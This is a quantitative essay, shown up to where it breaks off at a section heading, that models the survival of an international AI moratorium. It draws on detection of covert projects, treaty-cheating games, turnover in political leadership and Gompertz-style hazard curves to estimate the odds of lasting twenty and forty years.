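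Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so we don't know how well it would work in a serious dispute. Intelligence agencies could watch hiring and chip rentals, and police could run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join an illegal project.

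These methods are promising because the pool of frontier researchers is small. If a few hundred of them changed jobs and stopped publishing, someone might notice. The threat of prison would also reduce the number of attempts. In an informal, speculative estimate, Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to 1–10% of its level before the agreement.

The formula can also include whistleblowing. If each member of a project has a small, independent chance r of exposing it each month, a staff of n gives a finding rate of n × r. With an illustrative r of 0.2%, the chance of exposure within a year is 99% for a project of 200 people, 70% for 50 people, and 21% for ten. As training gets cheaper, projects become harder to find partly because they need fewer people as well as fewer chips.

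A 0.2% chance of exposure per employee is too high for a state that controls its staff. At that rate, a thousand employees would expose a programme in about two weeks, yet the Soviet bioweapons programme employed thousands of people and kept its scale secret for fourteen years.

AI could make covert projects either easier or harder to detect. Scher notes that AI systems able to do the research would be easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, though monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal objections. The AI Futures Project hopes for better lie detectors, and for AI auditors that could search private records and report only violations. Today's polygraphs are not reliable enough for screening, according to Scher, but investigators could use even a weak signal to decide where to look.

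Chip monitoring can't replace evidence from people when the banned activity is research. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But researchers need more compute to confirm that an idea works at scale, which would make them easier to detect.

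The AI Futures Project's case for Plan A combines these sources of evidence with the concentration of chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising that case, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop governments from monitoring the declared chips.

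### When the channels fail together

Several mediocre sources of evidence can together make a good one if they fail independently, because their chances of missing a project multiply. Suppose four independent channels, such as satellites, financial records, informants and interviews, each have a 50% chance of exposing a given project in time. The chance that all four miss it is 0.5^4, or about 6%, so together they have a 94% chance of detecting it. With ten such channels, the chance would be 99.9%.

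In practice, methods of detecting a secret project often fail for the same reason. The government running the project can obstruct inspectors, intimidate informants and control the relevant records. Aircraft need permission to fly over its territory, and checks on electricity use need cooperation from its power companies. Satellites don't need its consent, so they are valuable even though they can't see small sites.

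To see how much this matters, suppose that one project in five has protection good enough to defeat every channel. Each channel still catches 50% of projects overall, so it must catch 62.5% of the unprotected ones. The chance that all four miss is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^4 = 21.6%

The detection probability falls from 94% to 78%, and the hazard more than triples, even though no channel has got worse. Adding more channels barely helps, because the miss rate cannot fall below 20%. Multiplying miss rates therefore overstates the chance of detection unless the estimate includes a chance that all the channels fail at once.

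Uncertainty about m has a similar effect. If half of projects are careless, with a finding rate of 0.35 a month, and the other half are careful, with a rate of 0.05, the average is still 0.2. But over twelve months inspectors would catch only 72% of them, compared with 91% if every project had the average rate. They would catch nearly all the careless projects and fewer than half of the careful ones. It is better to calculate the miss rate separately for states, companies and small private groups, and then average the results, than to put an average finding rate into the formula.

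### From expected breaches to a probability

Allison and Herzog use the same structure in their model of secret nuclear weapons projects. They multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of missing one and add up the result over time:

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) [1 − Pr(Dₜ)] dt

Here λ(t) is the attempt rate, written a(t) above, and Pr(Dₜ) is the detection probability. R is the expected number of undetected projects, as the paper's table of parameters says. Where the paper introduces the integral, it mistakenly calls R the cumulative probability that a secret project evades discovery. R reaches 1.44 over ten years in the paper's worst scenario, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

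Converting it takes one more step. If attempts occur independently and inspectors catch or miss each one independently, the number of missed projects follows the Poisson distribution used earlier. The chance of no missed project is e^(−R), so the chance of at least one is

P(T) = 1 − e^(−R(T))

An R of 1.44 converts to a probability of 76%. Allison and Herzog make this conversion in their results. Skipping it makes little difference when R is small, since R = 0.17 gives 16%, but the error grows quickly as R rises. If every undetected project succeeds, R is the covert part of the cumulative hazard H.

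In the model, ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% yearly chance of starting a secret project, which gives an average of 0.05 attempts a year. The chance of detection depends on the gap between two indices, one for technology that helps evasion and one for technology that helps detection. The next table shows the results over ten years.

| Doubling time of evasion technology | R with ordinary detection | P with ordinary detection | P with large detection upgrades |
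| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 months | 0.17 | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 33% | 32% |
| 7 months, with more attempts as detection weakens | 1.44 | 76% | 59% |

Three large upgrades to detection in the first six years nearly eliminate the risk if evasion improves slowly, but hardly help if evasion improves so fast that it overtakes detection despite them. At 0.05 attempts a year, the expected number of attempts per decade is 0.5, so R = 0.40 means that inspectors miss 80% of attempts on average.

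The bottom row is the most useful for AI. Allison and Herzog let the attempt rate rise up to fourfold as evasion gains the advantage, which more than triples R. A forecast for a moratorium should also link the attempt rate to detection, because weaker detection would tempt more actors to try. For example, if detection fell from 90% to 70%, the hazard would triple. If the attempt rate also doubled in response, the hazard would rise sixfold.

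Their numbers come from judgements about nuclear technology, so they shouldn't be applied directly to AI. One of their sensitivity estimates also looks wrong. Their model sets a minimum 10% chance of detection, however good evasion becomes, and they say raising this minimum to 15% would halve R in the fastest scenarios. But R is proportional to one minus the minimum in their formula, so the change would lower R by only about 6%.

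The conversion also assumes independence, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If a leaked discovery prompted several groups to start projects at once, missed projects would come in clusters. The chance of at least one missed project would then be lower than the formula gives for the same R.

### What it takes to keep the hazard flat

If the number of attempts grows, inspectors have to improve just to keep the hazard where it is. For attempts that grow by a fraction g each year, the hazard stays constant only if

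1 − d(t) = (1 − d(0)) / (1 + g)^t

If, for illustration, attempts grow 10% a year, there will be about 45 times as many a year after forty years. If inspectors miss 20% of projects at the start, they would have to cut that rate to 20%/45, or about 0.4%, to keep the yearly number of missed projects from rising. That means catching about 249 projects in 250.

The required improvement looks smaller when we state it as a finding rate. Since the miss rate is e^(−mw), each year of 10% growth requires mw to rise by a fixed amount, about 0.095. The next table compares a response window that stays at twelve months with one that shrinks by an illustrative 5% a year.

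| Year | Highest miss rate allowed | Finding rate per month, 12-month window | Finding rate per month, shrinking window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1.1% | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.45 | 3.5 |

With a fixed window, inspectors would have to become 3.4 times faster over forty years, which better technology might make possible. With the shrinking window, they would have to become 26 times faster and find the average project within about nine days, even as projects got smaller and left less evidence.

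Even that wouldn't be enough if some projects were impossible to find. If every channel misses 1% of projects no matter how hard inspectors look, the hazard must start rising after about 31 years, when the permitted miss rate drops below 1%. Slower growth in attempts would relax the requirement much more than faster inspections could. If attempts levelled off at four times their starting rate, as in the earlier example with a floor on costs, a miss rate of 5% would keep the hazard flat indefinitely.

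## When a major power would leave or cheat

Nobody can easily shut down the United States or China the way governments can shut down a company that breaks the rules. If either country left, the halt would probably end. If either were caught cheating, the other would have to decide whether to start racing again. Each country's yearly chance of leaving or cheating depends on what it expects to gain by staying or by cheating, and on who is in power, so it would be misleading to count them as two more capable actors with a 0.5% yearly chance of trying.

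### What it takes to deter a secret advance

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development for three years. One country, the leader, is six months ahead. Either can secretly continue development. Both pay for monitoring, which detects a secret programme at a rate of m per month. If monitoring detects one within the response window w, the other country restarts its own and the two race. The chance that monitoring misses a secret programme throughout the window is e^(−mw), as for any covert project.

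Gan scores each outcome by combining the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It complies while the other cheats | 20% | 0.6 |

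In one example, survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4. If both countries comply, each expects half the control, worth 2, and loses 0.2 from the delay, so its score is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. These inputs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both race and score 1.0. With monitoring, cheating becomes a gamble that pays 3.2 if inspectors miss it and 1.0 if they find it in time. Complying is at least as good when

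e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 68%

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. With a twelve-month window, inspectors would need a finding rate of only 0.032 a month.

Monitoring at a rate of m a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m on the same scale. Cooperation raises each country's payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country would accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers payoffs by more than cooperation raises them.

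Deterrence is weak in this model, because a country that cheats at the threshold still has a 68% chance of success. It complies because the gamble isn't quite worth taking, so a leader who valued control a little more than Gan assumes would cheat and probably succeed. To cut the chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need a rate of 0.19 a month, close to the 0.2 used in the earlier examples. That would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth to either country. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. A forecaster should therefore give a deterred power some chance of cheating, and a high chance of success if it does.

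### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, but it has less to copy as the gap closes.

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but extra chips bring diminishing returns, so each country's research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up faster.

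| Months into the pause | Time to catch up | Finding rate needed to deter | Would both countries pay for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 a month | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 a month | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 a month | No |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. From then on, the benefits of cooperation are smaller than the cost of monitoring it, even though the leader's visible lead has not changed.

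Better terms can delay defection. If the two countries also commit to equal amounts of safety research and verify it, complying becomes less risky and therefore more valuable, which extends cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, too late in the three-year pause for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

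Other changes shorten the period of cooperation. If a country takes two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. Nearly equal rivals therefore have the most trouble cooperating, which matters because a US-China halt might well begin with China close behind.

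None of these dates is a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan's game covers one decision at a time and leaves out renegotiation, which could help the agreement survive, and false alarms, which could hurt it. The game also fixes the leader's own window at twelve months. If that window shrank too, and a year of full-speed progress was enough for the leader to win, the limit would move to month 12.4. Finally, the game counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts, so some of these successful breakouts would not amount to a breach.

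### What a compute freeze would change

The window shrinks only because compute grows. Gan doesn't model a compute freeze, but the paper's catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of its effect. With the paper's fitted inputs and constant compute, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it started in year one or year forty, and the monitoring needed for deterrence would stay affordable indefinitely.

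Even if chip production were frozen, better algorithms would increase a cheater's effective compute. The next table shows the results of Gan's equations with slower growth and the same illustrative payoffs and monitoring cost. Only the top row is Gan's own result.

| Yearly growth in a cheat's effective compute | When cooperation stops paying for its monitoring |
| --- | --- |
| 4x | 19 months |
| 2x | 3.5 years |
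| 1.6x | 5 years |
| 1.3x | 10 years |
| 1.1x | 27 years |
| None | Never |

On these assumptions, a halt lasting several decades needs both a freeze on chips and a ban on research that works very well.

According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock of compute would grow about fivefold a year under Plan A from 2030 to 2033, then by something like 1.3-fold to twofold a year until 2040. The plan's five-year pause falls in the slower period, so in Gan's model cooperation might last just long enough to cover it. But Plan A also lets China nearly catch up with the United States. If the two countries were equal and a twelve-month lead was decisive, compute growth of 1.6x a year would end cooperation after about two and a half years.

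A freeze also has a drawback, since hidden chips matter more when the total supply is smaller. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of them, but it might be decisive in a world that had dismantled most of its supply. Forethought still leans towards freezing hardware at first, partly because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy chips they had already built.

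### Fixing a minimum breakout time

An agreement could also set the response window directly. The Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment so that the country would stay at least a year away from having a bomb. Negotiators of an AI halt could likewise choose limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need a stated time to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI.

Some advocates want a breakout time of two or three years. Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for uranium because each advance in AI can speed up the next, so an estimated three years might turn out to be one. To get even that much time, governments might have to destroy the strongest existing models, since these already help researchers build their successors.

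This approach adapts to new discoveries better than a fixed compute ceiling. If someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, the authority running the halt would lower the amount of compute anyone could hold. But it would have to keep lowering that limit as algorithms improved. If they improved 1.3-fold a year, permitted compute would have to fall by 23% a year to keep the breakout time constant, leaving 7% of the original allowance after ten years and 0.5% after twenty. The governments that own the chips would have to agree to every cut.

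The Iran deal also shows that a long breakout time doesn't make a government less likely to leave an agreement, though it gives the other members time to respond if one does. The deal took effect in January 2016. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew the United States in May 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits.

### How much a cheat expects to win

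Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more hopeful about deterrence. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden uses. Their model is simpler than Gan's. Cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth W, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the first cheat's chance of winning otherwise, cheating pays only when

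W × (1 − D) × p > 1

With their illustrative W of 1.5 and D of 10%, p has to be above 74%. They think fast detection would keep p close to 50%, because the other side could join the race before the cheater got far ahead.

The result is sensitive to W. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, a state gains by cheating once its chance of winning exceeds 56%. Fear of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. With W at 1.5, no chance of winning is high enough to justify cheating once D exceeds a third. (The paper puts this threshold at 1/W, or two-thirds, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/W.) Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a rival than go extinct, and that allowing for this could make cheating more tempting.

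Verification that only monitors chips leaves both countries with large amounts of compute that they could turn to forbidden uses overnight, so the agreement could collapse suddenly. Chips that block forbidden uses avoid this risk, but a state that found a way around the block would gain a big lead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument from fear by claiming that a government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would help to enforce a ban as well as obey it. The page concedes that a leader might gamble if the odds looked like 95% for great power and 5% for extinction. It says that other powers would then have to threaten force and, if necessary, use it. As a precedent, it cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

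In Gan's model, however, fear of a race can weaken an agreement. A power tempted to cheat complies because its rival would restart development in response, but a rival that thinks a race would be suicidal won't restart. When Gan replaced the milder risks in the table of payoffs with those from the paper's simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, at first no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. After about six months of safety research, a race looked survivable enough for the threat of a restart to work, but cooperation then held only until month 10.4.

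A country that threatens to destroy a data centre avoids this problem, because it doesn't have to build the AI it fears. The threat is credible against a small state, but much less so between the United States and China, since an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

### Planning for the deal to fail

If compute grows for years under a deal and the deal then collapses, the race that follows will be faster than the one the deal prevented. Forethought calls this "dry tinder". It calculates that compute in Plan A grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

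Daniel Kokotajlo, a founder of the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal broke down, both sides should return roughly to where they were before it, with the newer data centres destroyed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains how. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so each would destroy its own as it left to stop the other from seizing them. Both would then use stored chips, in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working.

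Leaving would bring much less of a head start if governments believed in these arrangements, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry them out. A country that caught its rival cheating could destroy the rival's data centres and lose its own, or leave both standing and join the race. To prevent a quick rebuild, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The people making this choice might not be the ones who signed the deal, and a few days of hesitation could be fatal.

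A commenter under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that compute can't speed up everything, since some experiments take a week however many chips a lab has. That makes a one-day intelligence explosion hard to believe. But even if the explosion took several weeks, Gan's response windows of six to twelve months would be far too long late in the deal.

A critic of the AI Futures Project complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. Radar can detect missile launches, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project was dangerous, and they often disagree. China might also worry that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction over something unrelated. The United States might worry that China, if its economy depended less on AI chips, could gain an advantage by triggering it.

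The critic also thinks China may see no need for a deal if it expects to catch up anyway. One of Plan A's authors replies that the United States would then have more reason to want one, because the side falling behind usually does. This is a fair answer about signing the deal, but it also implies that, over decades, every shift in relative strength gives one side a new reason to leave.

Other countries could also cause the deal to collapse. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the countries hosting the data centres have their own interests and would bargain over them.

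Plan A's own team shares some of this pessimism. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one member estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years, or 6.9% a year if spread evenly. The similar guess quoted earlier came from the same team, so the two aren't independent. The post also puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to respond, at around 20%. That is twice the earlier guess, which was for a slightly different event.

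### A hazard for each change of leader

The Iran deal suggests a simple way to model political exit, which is to attach a risk to each change of leader. If each change carries a probability x of exit, the chance that the agreement survives n of them is

(1 − x)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that the governments maintaining a halt change leaders a total of ten times in forty years, and that each change carries a 5% chance of exit. The halt then has a 60% chance of surviving all ten changes. The cumulative hazard is 0.51, or about 1.3% a year on average. If the chance of exit is 2% per change, the halt's chance of survival is 82%, and if it is 10%, the chance of survival is 35%.

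Ten changes of leader may be too low an estimate. The United States holds ten presidential elections in forty years, though some keep the same president in office. The number also grows with every country the agreement can't do without. If there were five such countries, each changing leader every eight years, there would be 25 changes in forty years. If each change had a 5% chance of ending the agreement, the chance of it surviving all 25 would be 28%.

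These exits would cluster after changes of leadership. Trump took sixteen months to leave the Iran deal, so it makes sense to spread each 5% over about two years and assume a lower hazard the rest of the time. A successor from the same party is probably less likely to leave than one who campaigned against the agreement, so a forecaster who knows the election calendar can estimate the risk better than one who uses an average.

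The risks at successive changes aren't independent either. Suppose a halt is equally likely to have broad support, with a 1% chance of exit at each change, or to divide the parties, with a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of surviving ten changes rises to 65%. Each change the halt survives is also mild evidence that it has broad support.

This hazard overlaps with the rate estimated from past treaties, because some of those treaties ended because of a change of leader. Adding the two would count those exits twice. The turnover calculation is better used as a check on the treaty rate or a replacement for its political part.

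### From an uncertain deadline to a hazard curve

Gan's month 18.9 looks like a deadline. If a forecaster knew the true date, the hazard from this cause would be close to zero before it and very high afterwards. But nobody knows the date, because it depends on compute growth, monitoring costs and how much each government values control. Spreading the probability over many possible dates turns the deadline into a hazard curve:

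λ(t) = g(t) / S(t)

Here g(t) is the probability per year that the deadline falls at time t, and S(t) is the chance that it hasn't yet come.

Suppose, for illustration, that the median deadline is ten years, roughly what Gan's model gives if effective compute grows 1.3-fold a year. Suppose also that the deadline has about a two-thirds chance of falling between five and twenty years, and that it follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

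| Year | Chance that the deadline hasn't come | Hazard rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99% | 2% a year |
| 5 | 84% | 8% a year |
| 10 | 50% | 11% a year |
| 20 | 16% | 11% a year |
| 40 | 2% | 8% a year |

The hazard rises as the likely dates of defection approach, then later falls slightly because of the same selection effect that makes old treaties look safer. A moratorium that lasts forty years is probably one where compute grew slowly or monitoring was cheap.

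The curve assumes that the agreement ends as soon as a government would gain more by defecting than by cooperating. Governments might keep cooperating for a while out of habit or fear of the race that would follow, which would shift the curve later. They might also leave early. If each expects the other to quit in year ten, each has a reason to quit in year nine, and then in year eight. Uncertainty about the date weakens this reasoning, because neither side knows when it would have to leave to be first.

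## Calculating survival over twenty and forty years

If the number of capable actors grows by a steady percentage each year and nothing else changes, the hazard from their projects grows by the same percentage. The simplest formula for a hazard of this kind is

λ(t) = h₀ × e^(gt)

where h₀ is the hazard at the start of the halt and g is its yearly growth rate. The English actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed this formula in 1825 to describe human death rates, which double roughly every eight years of adult life. That corresponds to a g of about 8.7%.

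To get the cumulative hazard, we add up λ(t) over the whole period. The integral of e^(gt) is e^(gt)/g, so between year 0 and year T

H(T) = (h₀/g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

and the chance of survival is e^(−H), as before. If g is zero, the formula would divide by zero, and H is simply h₀ × T. The next table uses an illustrative starting hazard of 1% a year.

| Growth in hazard (g) | Surviving 20 years | Surviving 40 years | Hazard in year 40 | Years until survival falls to 50% |
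| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 67% | 1% a year | 69 |
| 5% a year | 71% | 28% | 7.4% a year | 30 |
| 10% a year | 53% | 0.5% | 55% a year | 21 |

If the annual risk of a breach grows by 10% a year, it rises slightly faster than an adult's annual risk of death. The moratorium then has about even odds of lasting twenty years, but almost no chance of lasting forty.

The formula uses g as a continuous rate, so a hazard that rises 10% each year has a g of ln(1.10), or 9.5%. This gives a forty-year survival of 1.0%, compared with 0.5% for a g of 10%. The difference hardly matters over twenty years.

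*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) is the closest published precedent, though it concerns a different danger. It models E people or groups who could each end civilisation, each with a yearly probability P of doing so. E and P correspond to N and q in the attempt rate, except that Sotos's model has no inspectors, so every attempt succeeds. If E is constant, the median survival time of civilisation is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If E grows by 1% a year, a median that would have been 600 years falls to about 190.

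Sotos describes growth as a speeding-up of time, which helps in reading the table above. Forty years with 5% growth carry as much risk as 128 years at the starting hazard. With 10% growth, the equivalent is 536 years.

He leaves growth out of his main model because any realistic rate gives nonsensical results over very long periods, and he marks his results as doubtful once E has grown a millionfold. Forty years of growth at 10% multiplies the hazard by only 55, far below a millionfold, but there may not be 55 times as many actors.

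### Working backwards from a target

We can also start with the survival we want and solve for the starting hazard:

h₀ = −ln(S) × g / (e^(gT) − 1)

For even odds, −ln(S) is 0.693. The next table shows the highest starting hazard that would meet each target.

| Growth in hazard (g) | 50% chance of lasting 20 years | 50% chance of lasting 40 years | 90% chance of lasting 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
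| None | 3.5% a year | 1.7% a year | 0.26% a year |
| 5% a year | 2.0% a year | 0.54% a year | 0.08% a year |
| 10% a year | 1.1% a year | 0.13% a year | 0.02% a year |

To have even odds of lasting forty years, a moratorium whose hazard grows 10% a year has to start out thirteen times safer than one with a constant hazard. Its first-year risk would have to be about one in 5,000 for a 90% chance of lasting that long. The treaty record can't show that any agreement is that safe, since even fifty years without a breach leaves an upper bound of about 6% on the annual risk.

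This version of the calculation is useful in arguments about whether a long halt is realistic. Someone who thinks a halt will probably last forty years, and accepts that its hazard will grow 5% a year, must believe that the starting hazard is below 0.54%. That number may be easier to debate than the forty-year forecast.

### When another shape fits better

A Gompertz hazard starts above zero and never stops growing. Three alternatives suit other situations:

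- **Weibull.** The hazard is a × t^(b−1), so H = a × T^b / b. If b is above 1, the hazard starts at zero and rises, which suits a danger that takes years to develop, such as a slow project on a small stock of hidden chips. If b is below 1, the hazard falls with age, which suits an agreement that gets stronger as governments get used to it.
- **Stepped.** The hazard stays flat and then jumps, for example when an election changes the government or inspectors get new equipment. H is each rate multiplied by the number of years it applies, all added together. For an expiry date, multiply survival by the chance of getting past it, as before.
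- **Levelling off.** The hazard grows at first and then approaches a ceiling. This suits a danger that depends on the number of capable actors, because that number has a limit.

Timing is important when the steps are improvements in inspection. In Allison and Herzog's model of secret bomb projects, when evasion technology is improving quickly, upgrading inspections two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does.

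The five illustrative hazards below all give a 71% chance of lasting twenty years.

| Shape of the hazard | Surviving 20 years | Surviving 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant at 1.7% a year | 71% | 51% |
| Starts at 1%, grows 10% a year at first, levels off at 3% | 71% | 41% |
| Stepped: 1% for 15 years, then 3.9% | 71% | 32% |
| Gompertz: starts at 1%, grows 5% a year | 71% | 28% |
| Weibull: rises in a straight line from zero to 3.4% in year 20 | 71% | 26% |

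A forecaster can correctly estimate the moratorium's chance of surviving twenty years and still be badly wrong about forty. Twenty years without a breach wouldn't show which shape of the risk curve is right.

Demographers have trouble choosing a shape for the hazard curve even with plenty of data. Feehan (2017), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, fitted nine formulas to deaths after age 80 in 360 groups, each made up of people born in the same country in the same year. Formulas in which the rise in death rates can slow tended to fit better than those in which rates keep growing exponentially, but no formula fitted best for every group. For French women born in 1872, the best formula changed when he cut the sample to about 30% of its size. Feehan also points out that two different theories about individuals can predict the same pattern of deaths. With no moratorium breaches to count,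 a forecaster has to choose the shape by asking what causes the hazard to rise and what could stop the rise.

### A worked example with three causes

The risks from different causes of breach grow at different rates, so it is better to give each cause its own hazard and add the hazards up. Sotos suggests a similar extension, with separate values of E and P for each group of actors. The example below has three causes, and all of its inputs are illustrative.

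Political exit has a constant hazard of 1% a year, slightly below the 1.3% from the turnover calculation and well below the 2.5% from the treaty record. Keeping it constant tends to overstate the chance of survival if, as Gan argues, growing compute makes cooperation harder to sustain.

The annual hazard of a breach by a covert state project starts at 0.4%. This could reflect states making 0.1 attempts a year, inspectors missing 8% of them, and half of the missed projects succeeding. The hazard then grows by 6% a year. If costs fall 1.1-fold a year and α is 0.5, slightly under 5 percentage points of that growth come from more states becoming capable. The rest comes from projects getting harder to find.

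Small actors (companies and private groups) start with a hazard of 0.02% a year, or one chance in 5,000, which grows 15% a year. The same fall in costs increases the number of capable firms by about 9.5% a year, because α is close to 1 for firms. The other 5.5 points of growth again come from weaker detection.

The calculation has three steps. First, find the cumulative hazard for each cause. For state projects over twenty years, this is

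(0.004 / 0.06) × (e^1.2 − 1) = 0.0667 × 2.32 = 0.155

Second, add the three results. Third, convert the total into a survival probability with e^(−H).

| Cause | Starting hazard | Growth | Cumulative hazard, 20 years | Cumulative hazard, 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political exit | 1% a year | None | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Covert state projects | 0.4% a year | 6% a year | 0.155 | 0.668 |
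| Small actors | 0.02% a year | 15% a year | 0.025 | 0.537 |
| Total | 1.42% a year | | 0.380 | 1.605 |
| **Chance of survival** | | | **68%** | **20%** |

A moratorium is much less likely to be breached in its first twenty years than in the next twenty, because the yearly chance of a breach rises over time. If it lasts twenty years, it has only a 29% chance of lasting another twenty.

| Year | Political exit | State projects | Small actors | Total hazard | Chance of surviving to this year |
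| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.09% | 1.8% | 85% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 68% |
| 30 | 1% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.2% | 47% |
| 40 | 1% | 4.4% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20% |

Small actors supply 7% of the cumulative hazard by year 20 and 33% by year 40. They become a greater danger than politics in year 26 and a greater danger than states in year 33. An inspectorate that planned only for the threats visible in its first decade would almost entirely overlook them.

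The competing-risks formula given earlier divides the 80% chance of a breach within forty years into 34 percentage points for states, 26 for politics and 20 for small actors. Small actors account for a third of the cumulative hazard but cause only a quarter of the breaches, because something else has often ended the agreement before they become dangerous.

Fitting a single Gompertz curve to the total hazard would be a mistake. At the start, the total is 1.42% and grows by only 1.9% a year, because the constant political part dilutes the growth in the other two. By year 40, the total is growing by 11% a year, so projecting the two starting numbers forward gives a 43% chance of lasting forty years, more than double the right answer.

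Demographers face this problem when they model death rates. A risk that doesn't depend on age, such as the risk of accidents, is called a Makeham term, after the actuary who added it to Gompertz's formula in 1860. *Boundary inference for the Makeham term in mortality models* (Patricio, 2026) explains that leaving this term out of a model where it belongs makes the growth rate look too low.

### If the growth levels off

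The small-actor hazard in this example grows 400-fold in forty years, which is hard to believe given the limits on costs and capable actors discussed earlier. Detection also can't get any worse once inspectors miss every project.

Patricio gives a standard formula for a Gompertz hazard that levels off. Written in terms of the ceiling L, it is

λ(t) = h₀e^(gt) / (1 + (h₀/L)(e^(gt) − 1))

While the hazard is far below L, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the hazard grows at nearly the full rate g. Later the top and bottom grow together and the hazard settles at L. The cumulative hazard is

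H(T) = (L/g) × ln(1 + (h₀/L)(e^(gT) − 1))

If the small-actor hazard levels off at an illustrative 1% a year, fifty times its starting value, its forty-year total falls from 0.537 to 0.147. We can also cap the state hazard at an illustrative 1.6% a year, four times its starting value. Allison and Herzog also use a fourfold limit for their attempt rate, though they base it on plausibility, not precedent.

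| Version of the example | Surviving 20 years | Surviving 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No levelling off | 68% | 20% |
| Small actors level off at 1% a year | 69% | 30% |
| States also level off at 1.6% a year | 71% | 41% |

The two ceilings double the chance that the moratorium lasts forty years but barely change the chance that it lasts twenty. How gradually the growth slows matters much less. If the small-actor hazard grew at 15% a year until it reached 1% and then stayed there, forty-year survival would be 28% instead of 30%.

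With both ceilings, the total hazard approaches 3.6% a year, including the 1% for politics. At that rate, a moratorium's chance of survival halves every 19 years. If the hazards kept growing instead, the moratorium would almost certainly fail within a decade or two of year forty.

### Drawing the inputs from ranges

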